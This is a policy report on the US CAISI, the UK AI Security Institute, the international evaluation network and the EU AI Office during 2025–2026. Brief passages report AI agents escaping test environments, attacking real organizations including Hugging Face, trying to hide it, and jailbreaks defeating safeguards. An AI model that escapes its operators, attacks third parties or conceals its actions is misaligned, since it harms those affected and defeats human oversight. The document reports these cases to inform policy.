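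The pattern does not fit the security argument very well. The Kimi K3 report gave detailed hacking results for a model with weak safeguards, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. An attacker could have learned at least as much from that as from a report on an American model whose developer can still block misuse. The missing propaganda findings have nothing to do with hacking. Officials may have allowed reports that showed America ahead and held back those that might embarrass American companies. Equally, the companies may have shared confidential information about their own models when Moonshot had not, and nobody outside the government can tell which explanation is right.

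The pause has also lasted longer than its stated purpose might suggest. The White House completed its testing framework in August but decided to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. As of early December, there was still no new public report on an American model.

### The decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June, shortly after Anthropic publicly released a version of Mythos with added safeguards, the government made its most forceful intervention yet against an AI company's products. Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down Mythos and a related model, Fable. Because the letter came from the department that contains CAISI, one might expect that CAISI's tests prompted it.

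They seem to have had little effect. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the models' capabilities and that his staff apparently tested the model a few days before it went offline. But it attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* adds that Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic's models to Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

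CAISI also played only a peripheral role in the decision about OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose release the administration delayed and then approved. The companies' reports on their models also suggest that CAISI's role was limited. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that CAISI found. This may partly reflect secrecy, since a company could not easily publish a finding that the government wanted to keep private.

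Most of this evidence comes from anonymous officials, and Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, was arguing for a stronger CAISI. That gave it some reason to emphasize the institute's importance, yet it reported that the institute mattered little. No account describes CAISI's measurements as a leading factor in these decisions. A technical office can influence a decision without anyone mentioning it, for example by ruling out an exaggerated claim in a meeting, but there is no sign that CAISI could have stopped any of these decisions.

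### From CAISI to CAISSI

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months. He left while Washington was rethinking how to police frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). He gave no public reason, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026). Khanna's letter says in one place that Fall resigned and in another, citing public reports, that the White House ousted him. The claim that he was ousted needs better evidence. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director and still holds both jobs.

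The second renaming mostly changed the vocabulary. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and agencies adopted the phrase in the autumn. NIST's web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017, last edited 30 September 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI. Its tasks on NIST's website are worded much as before, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The reorganization around it mattered more. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President Vance among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios,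 who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

That reason is plausible. In June, Fall and Cairncross both held technical meetings in Washington, while Bessent dealt with the companies and Lutnick signed the letters. If CAISI's tests had little effect on the outcome, moving the testers closer to the decision-makers is one sensible remedy.

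The request for informal reports to a White House office, which came to light in November, made critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, according to ABC News. There is no evidence that it has changed a test result, but the informality is still a problem because it leaves little record of who asked for what. If a worrying result reached the White House and went no further, Congress might never find out. The White House did not answer the reporters' specific questions, but said that Trump had set up his new force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

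### Who defended the institute

The institute had defenders in both parties and in the industry. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI shortly before the publishing halt became public. This was partly self-interest, since a company would rather deal with one expert office than several rival ones, but it also showed that the institute still had the trust of a developer it tests.

Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and, "to the extent possible", to let it publish. He praised the NSA's expertise and made his case in terms the administration already accepted. He argued that CAISI's reports had shown how Chinese models compared with American ones and had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's. Three weeks later CAISI released its report on GLM-5.2. The letter may have helped, but there is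 no direct evidence that it did, and CAISI might have published the report anyway.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote a much sharper letter on 13 August. He asked Lutnick to justify the departures of both directors, the deletion of the web page and the halt on reports, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He also raised the case of Kimi K3, which had reportedly escaped from a test environment onto the open internet that month. Khanna asked for answers by 1 September, but none seems to have become public, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

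Both men focused on China, which shows that support for the institute is safest on that issue. Neither complained specifically that Americans could no longer read about American models, though Budd's request would have covered those reports too. Neither could force a reply. Budd was one senator writing to his own party's White House, and Khanna belonged to the minority. Democrats will run the House committees from January 2027, and a committee can subpoena documents that a single member can only request. Some members of both parties also want to write the institute into law, which would protect it more than a letter would.

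### Three explanations

One could blame what happened on a campaign to discredit the institute, the administration's dislike of Anthropic, or competition between agencies for work that had become valuable.

| Event | Campaign against the institute | Hostility to Anthropic | Contest between agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, June 2025 | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | Little evidence | Fits | Possible |
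| Deleted web page, May 2026 | Possible | Does not fit | Possible |
| Executive order and publishing halt, June 2026 | Little evidence | Fits in part | Fits |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Plan to move three officials, October 2026 | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

A delegitimation campaign can explain the events of 2025, when a cabinet secretary used his office to accuse the institute of censorship and took "safety" out of its name. But he did not question whether the government should test models, and the new name and mission apparently satisfied him. When officials restricted the institute a year later, they cited security and coordination and did not revive the censorship charge. Officials also signed up three more companies for it to test, which people trying to destroy an agency's reputation don't usually do. Sacks's telephone call is closer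 to a campaign, but he was trying to stop an executive order that, in its final form, took work away from CAISI.

Hostility to Anthropic is the best explanation for Burns's removal, but it cannot explain much else. The deleted web page concerned three of Anthropic's competitors, the administration held up an OpenAI model too, and CAISI's agreement with Anthropic continued. An even better counterexample is Paul Christiano, who once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive but was still the institute's head of AI safety in July, three months after Burns left. An administration trying to remove everyone with ties to the company would very likely have removed him.

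The timing fits a contest between agencies. CAISI worked in relative peace for ten months after its renaming, and its troubles began in the month that Anthropic announced Mythos. From then on, the Treasury, the NSA, the cyber director's office and the White House science office all wanted a role in testing. According to people who spoke to Axios, Cairncross and Bessent were openly at odds, and Cairncross complained that the Treasury had become too involved. By October the NSA had its own Super Intelligence Security Center, which co-wrote the guidance on incidents (NSA, 2026). The plan to move CAISSI's senior people also looks like something the winner of such a contest would do, since officials who thought the institute was worthless would have dismissed its staff instead of trying to take them.

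This explanation also has gaps. It relies heavily on unnamed officials, who are often parties to the contest. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute about six months earlier. If so, Lutnick gave up some control voluntarily, which would be odd in a turf war. But the official may have been presenting a defeat as the department's own idea. The dispute was also about policy, since Bessent took the risks from frontier models more seriously than Sacks did.

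The contest between agencies remains the best single explanation of what happened to the institute in 2026, though Burns's removal is a partial exception. If this explanation is right, a better reputation would not have saved the institute much trouble, because companies, a Republican senator and a senior House Democrat already thought well of its work. It lost ground because stronger agencies wanted that work too, and it had no law, large budget or permanent director to keep them out.

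### The institute in December 2026

The institute still exists, and no senior official has publicly proposed closing it. But its existence depends on the Commerce Department, which has renamed the institute twice in 16 months without needing anyone else's permission.

The institute's written mandate has also survived, and in some ways grown. The 2025 plan added work on Chinese models, and the October guidance covers AI systems that escape their operators' control, a subject the new name might have seemed to exclude. However, the institute's mission is to lead "unclassified" evaluations. Since June, an executive order has placed the classified measurement of hacking ability, probably the most important test the government now runs, outside the institute.

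The institute has little money and a small staff. The $10 million a year reported by the Associated Press covers only the money from Congress. The institute also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology, so it had about $15 million to spend in 2026. The loan probably explains why published comparisons with the much larger British budget differ. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that CAISI could review every new model in the 90 days that the draft order allowed, and cited a recent three-month period in which developers released six. The final order cut the time to 30 days. Transformer reports, however, that the institute is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Any plan that takes away three of its leaders therefore weakens it considerably.

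The institute has also lost some independence, although it is hard to measure how much. Its acting director runs a large agency as well, and the White House has removed one director, restricted publication and asked staff to report to it informally.

The institute's influence now varies by audience. Foreign-policy officials and businesses can still use its reports on Chinese models. Americans who want a public test of an American model have to rely on the British institute, private evaluators or the developer. Inside the government, CAISI had little say over Mythos, Fable or GPT-5.6 in the summer, but CAISSI has a role in the new testing framework. Its former leaders may have more influence if they work for Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House. The institute would then have to replace them on a $15 million budget.

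## The UK AI Security Institute and the international network

The British institute has had a much easier time than its American counterpart. It has served three prime ministers from two parties, and it still publishes test results on new American models. But it has no more legal protection than the US institute, because Parliament has never passed a law creating it.

### From Sunak to Burnham

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. At a hearing, the chair of a parliamentary committee remarked on the taskforce's "continual name changes".

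Labour won the July 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" of the companies that build the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a coming bill would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. No such bill followed. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, found only a narrower power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used this power by October.

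The institute remains a team inside a ministry. At the end of November 2026, its website listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although ministers have rearranged the departments around it. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works from the Cabinet Office and attends cabinet, and an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance reports directly to the prime minister. Several offices with an interest in AI could start to compete, as they did in Washington, but so far the institute seems to have gained from ministers' attention.

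The UK institute has about six to eight times as much funding as the US institute, depending on the estimate, and more than 100 technical specialists. It had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). The US institute had completed more than 40 evaluations by May on far less money, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

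The 2026 Budget put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The institute will share that sum with several larger programmes, so its own gain could be modest.

The institute's leadership changed in 2026 without a public fight. Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute, left two full-time jobs at the end of September: chief technology officer of the institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributed this to personal circumstances. She stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI taskforce. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's two directors, had advised Sunak on AI. A Labour government that wanted a partisan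 institute would probably not have kept him as a director.

### From "safety" to "security"

Kyle announced the institute's new name in February 2025. In his statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he argued that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on." He said the staff would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Their work, he said, did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination, which his department handled elsewhere. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the intelligence agencies.

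Kyle was wrong to say "always", because Sunak's government launched the institute in 2023 with a promise to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. The change therefore narrowed the institute's mandate. It also left a gap in testing frontier models for bias, since the department's main alternative, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, was a small grant competition that did not test them.

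The timing of the new name also suggests a concession. On 11 February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Kyle announced the name three days later. The AI Now Institute responded to the announcement by objecting that a body so close to the military and the companies would examine their systems too lightly.

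The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, has the opposite worry and has long argued that governments give too much weight to speculative dangers from AI. Someone with that view could complain that the renaming changed too little, since the institute kept studying how AI might escape human control. In his own statement, Kyle defended that work and cited the International AI Safety Report to support the idea that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

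The institute's later output mostly supports the view that it adapted and kept its main work going. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It also kept some work on social questions, apparently including subjects near free speech. Later that year its researchers published *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a set of experiments with almost 77,000 people. They found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

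Both readings are partly right. Kyle dropped the institute's work on bias and discrimination, which its staff had not prioritized, and kept their priority, the testing of dangerous capabilities. He may also have protected the institute from a later attack. When Lutnick accused the US institute of censorship in June 2025, the same accusation would have been harder to make in Britain because Kyle had already said that free speech was not the institute's business. There is no evidence that he intended this. The change most hurt those who wanted the state to test frontier models for discrimination, because no other British body took over that work.

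### Findings that developers would rather not see

Under its new name, the institute has continued to find faults in companies' products before their release. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords said it had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their launch. According to the exchange in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some of these could have allowed users to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch but did not address the specific findings. Anthropic's own report on the models listed vulnerabilities the institute had found, which supports the peer's account.

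The institute also publishes findings that embarrass the whole industry. For a report on trends in frontier AI, its staff found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to Computer Weekly. They also reported that safeguards had improved. Over several generations of models, the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request) rose from minutes to several hours.

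In August 2026 the institute disclosed an embarrassing incident of its own. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking test. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that staff had given AI agents access to the open internet and switched off some of the agents' safety filters. They ran the same challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published its account a week later.

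The institute was right to disclose this incident quickly. But the incident still gives its opponents strong material, because a government laboratory accidentally exposed the public to AI agents. Prompt disclosure makes it harder to accuse the institute of a cover-up, but it would not protect the institute from the damage of a second, similar incident.

### The pressure of autumn 2026

Like the institute, OpenAI lost control of its agents that summer. They escaped from an internal test, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. In September the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter that UK Parliament published. The same month the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a new oversight body with power over the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee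 calls for new AI safety law*).

The government's position was already moving, though it was still a long way from a bill. In July 2025 a minister, asked about statutory powers for the institute, gave the standard reply that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). By 23 September 2026 Narayan (2026) was telling the chair of another Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

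On 12 October, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, extended a programme that uses AI to find security flaws in government software, and promised plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. He also said he would consider adding AI risks to a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. None of this gave the institute a legal right to test anything. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) included his message to AI companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This was good advice, but he had no power to enforce it.

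In the October statement, Narayan said that ministers had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" the institute's access to the most powerful models before release. This suggests that the government was not sure of keeping that access. Narayan also confirmed that the institute's scientists were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon and other new models.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took evidence the next day from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Ten days later, the magazine article *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading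 a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

The committee reported on 18 November. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the institute's "invaluable work" but listed ten gaps in Britain's defences. The gaps that bear most on the institute are:

- no statutory power to obtain access to models
- no independent check on companies' safety claims
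- no duty to report serious incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee called for a regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to halt models. It also wanted developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

### The directors' letter

Eleven days after the committee's report, de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote a four-page letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham read two passages from it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and published the whole letter that afternoon. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) also published it on the institute's website, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

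The directors warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could one day build more capable AI without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives the conclusion that Burnham read out, in which the directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

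Some of the evidence came from the institute, which had found in its own tests that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then had improved even faster (Woollacott 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

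The evidence on AI research came mostly from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog, summarizes several of the figures:

| Source of the figure | Early 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI agents' work per researcher per working day | Half an eight-hour day | Nearly six eight-hour days |
| Anthropic: share of its research and development that AI leads, under human supervision | Under 1% (February) | 26% |

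METR used internal company data to estimate that models were improving about twice as fast as a result. These figures could all be right, but the institute could not have produced them itself. It depends on what developers choose to tell it about what may be its most important question.

The letter is hard to dismiss as alarmism because the directors stated their uncertainty plainly. A better criticism is about how ministers used it. The letter was dated Sunday 29 November, and the next day Burnham used it to launch four principles for a global agreement. He wants the G20 to adopt the agreement under British leadership in 2027. The principles cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and using AI for good. He offered other countries the institute's expertise and promised that the institute would publish details of proposed international standards before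 the G20 met in Miami.

That is a great deal of influence for a technical body. American officials told the US institute to stop reporting on its reviews, while the British prime minister asked for publication because the findings supported his policy. If the directors had concluded that his plan would not work, they could have written a similar letter but would have had no right to publish it. The British institute is also becoming closely linked to one politician's project, and his successor may not share his enthusiasm.

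### Should the tester have power to enforce?

The committee wants the institute to keep testing models and another body to handle enforcement. The usual argument is that companies speak more freely to people who cannot punish them. If the staff who ask for a model without safeguards could also fine the company or block a release, its lawyers would probably tell it to hand over as little as possible.

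Separating measurement from regulation could also protect the science. A regulator that has blocked or approved a model has a reason to look for evidence that supports its decision and not for evidence against it. Regulatory decisions also make enemies, which an institute that only measures can partly avoid. Britain similarly has one body to investigate air crashes and another to regulate airlines, so that pilots and engineers can talk frankly to the investigators.

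The case against starts with Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. The institute found weaknesses in them and told Anthropic, but could do nothing more when the company released them. The peer who raised this concluded that voluntary cooperation was "wholly insufficient" and that the institute should be able to delay or prevent a launch. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, gave another example when he questioned Burnham. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

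Skilled testers are also scarce, and a new regulator would compete for them with both the institute and the companies. If the regulator couldn't hire enough, it would have to rely on the institute's results. Companies would then know that anything they told the institute could reach the regulator, which would remove much of the benefit of keeping the two separate.

The minister, Narayan, compared the institute to Britain's first factory inspectors in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech he gave on the day of the October statement. Earlier laws had failed because there was no one to enforce them, so Parliament created an inspectorate of four in 1833. The comparison supports the other side of the argument more than his own, since those inspectors could enter a mill and prosecute its owner.

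The two sides are partly arguing about different powers, the right to test a model and the right to stop its release, which the committee lists as separate gaps. Air accident investigators have a legal right to enter a crash site and take evidence, though they don't regulate anyone. Parliament could give the institute a similar right of access and leave the decision to halt a model with a regulator or a minister. This would fix the institute's greatest weakness without making it a judge of its own findings. It would damage some friendly relationships with companies, but the institute can't depend much on a company that cooperates only while it is free to refuse.

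A British law would still have limited reach. The committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China. Britain could keep a model off its market, which would give the companies some reason to cooperate, but it could not easily stop them training the model or selling it elsewhere.

### What other parties think of it

No large British party has yet targeted the institute. The Conservatives have good reason not to, since they founded it, and Burnham publicly credited Sunak with establishing "a global asset". The committee that praised its work has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. In the Lords debate, one peer called it one of the leading bodies in the world. Another, who wanted to give it legal powers, complained that it could not do enough, which is nearly the opposite of what American politicians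 complained about in 2025.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. A committee report is not party policy, and members who agree that the institute does good science may disagree sharply about a regulator. Reform UK, which led national opinion polls for much of 2025, has no seat on the committee. The institute has survived a change of government, but both governments supported it. No British prime minister has yet tried to weaken it, so its record is weak evidence of how it would fare under one who did.

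### The international network

The institute also coordinates an international network of similar bodies. Governments agreed to form the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, although it has several of the world's leading AI developers.

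The network's members share methods and run joint tests. Two laboratories can get different scores for the same model because they word a question differently or give the model different tools. Joint tests help members find such differences and agree on a common method. In 2025 Singapore led an exercise that tested AI agents in several languages and checked, among other things, whether they leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud. An agent that refuses a request in English may accept it in another language, and a network with Kenyan, Korean and Japanese members can spot this more easily than Britain could alone.

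In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The United States remained a member. The new name omits "safety", a word the US institute had dropped from its own name six months earlier, which presumably made it easier for the Americans to stay. As with the British renaming, the work continued under the new name. The members had little else to concede, because the network has no power over them or over any company.

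### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and the British institute provides its secretariat. About 30 countries, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, nominated members of an advisory panel for the first full edition. Kyle (2025) sent that edition to Parliament on 29 January 2025.

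The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. A hostile government therefore cannot delay or weaken the AI report, though it also has less reason to feel bound by it. The writers describe the evidence without recommending policies, which keeps them out of some disputes.

The second edition of the report appeared in February 2026 with support from China, the EU and others. But the United States, which took part in the first edition, declined to back the second, Time magazine reported.

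### Working without the United States

The report can do without American backing, as it has once already. Its writers work mainly from published research, including a great deal by Americans, and need no government's permission to read it, so losing American support does not make the findings harder to produce. The loss probably does make them easier to ignore in Washington.

The network could also continue without the United States, up to a point. The 2025 exercise on agents went ahead without American participation, and the remaining members can test any open-weight model, including the leading Chinese ones. To that extent, the network resembles the WTO's interim appeals arrangement, which also works without the United States.

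The WTO arrangement's members supply everything it needs, but most of the models that matter most to the network belong to American companies. Britain has been able to test them early because the companies agreed and the American government did not object. In June 2026 that government's action against Anthropic took Mythos and Fable offline around the world for 18 days, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A peer told the Lords that the company had been given less than 90 minutes to act. The British government could only monitor the situation and stay in touch with American officials.

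A less visible risk is that the new American testing framework may stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders do not know whether it does, because the White House has not released it. Conner (2026) pointed this out in *The Many Open Questions* a day after Narayan announced that Britain still had access. The December test of OpenAI's newest models shows that Britain still had access then. If Washington ended that access, the British institute would keep its staff, budget and supporters in Parliament, but it would have to wait until each American model was on sale and test the version with the safeguards on.

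## The EU AI Office and the pressure to weaken the AI Act

Unlike the British institute, the EU AI Office has a legal right of access to models. It enforces the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, against companies that offer general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, in Europe. Before most of the Act applied, companies and the US government were pressing the EU to delay or soften it. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's requirements by a year or more, but it left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged and gave the Office more to supervise.

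### What the Office can do to a developer

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for serious dangers, reduce those dangers, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

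Enforcement starts with a request for information. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. If documents don't settle the matter, the Office can evaluate the model. Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026) describes procedural rules adopted on 20 July that cover how evaluators get access, for example through an API (a channel that lets software send requests to a model).

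The Commission can then order the company to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce them only a year later, so a developer that ignored the rules during that first year risked little more than embarrassment.

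### The first four months

The Office first used its powers on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Office had asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Some of these companies had not published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal requests.

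In July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic then said that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during tests. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters on 11 September that it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

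OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The reports do not mention an investigation of Google, although *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident that Google disclosed in September.

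The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both sets of attacks happened during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly, but lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers such failures. The answer may depend largely on whether each model was already on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but may not require companies to report future ones.

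It is also unclear how quickly the EU heard about the break-in. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the post.

By early December the Office was not publicly known to have compelled an evaluation, issued an order or imposed a fine. Four months is too short to conclude that it is reluctant to act, since the Commission's competition cases often take years. But campaigners worry about the precedent. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups wrote to the Commission, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the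 first three to six months to "set the tone for years", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### Part of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, not an independent agency. The Commission set it up by its own decision in January 2024, and the Act gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, which acts through the Office. The European Parliament had asked in 2023 for an independent body with its own legal personality, but the final law did not create one.

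The commissioners are politicians with goals besides enforcing the AI Act. They negotiate trade with the United States, promote European AI companies and propose changes to EU law, including the AI Act itself. In September 2025, Reuters reported that the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had held up a competition fine against Google while the EU waited for lower American tariffs on European cars. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, so the delay did little harm. But a regulator outside the Commission would not have needed the trade commissioner's agreement, and a large fine under the AI Act could be held up in the same way.

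Being inside the Commission also gives the Office access to experienced lawyers and to colleagues who have already taken the largest technology companies to court. A small separate agency might have been easier for companies to outspend and for governments to neglect.

The Commission could rename the AI Office, move it or merge it with another unit without asking Parliament. But the Commission would still be responsible under the Act for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

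### The letter asking for a pause

On 3 July 2025, a month before those rules took effect, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop". Their companies included Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, France's leading AI developer. The executives complained that the rules were unclear and overlapping, and wanted to delay both the duties on general-purpose models and those on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

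The letter was coordinated lobbying, not a delegitimation campaign. The companies objected to the timing and complexity of the rules but did not question whether the Office should exist, and they proposed a change that would resolve their complaint.

Regnier replied the next day that "there is no stop the clock". He was right about general-purpose models, but four months later the Commission itself proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

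### The code of practice

The Act describes the duties of companies that make general-purpose models only briefly. To show companies how to meet these duties, the Office arranged for independent experts to write a code of practice with advice from about 1,000 participants. Signing is voluntary. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. The experts published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

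Some technology companies said that the draft code demanded more than the Act did, while several members of the European Parliament complained that a later draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, said that model developers had privileged access to the drafters. Consulting the developers was sensible, but that access also gave them more chance to shape their own obligations.

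Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, still have to obey the Act and must prove in some other way that they do. The AI Office can still demand Meta's documents, and since 2 August 2026 it can fine Meta for withholding them.

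### American objections

The US government also objected to the code. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose it. Vice President Vance had attacked European regulation in Paris two months earlier. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations hurt American companies. In November Lutnick told European ministers to change their digital rules if they wanted lower US steel tariffs.

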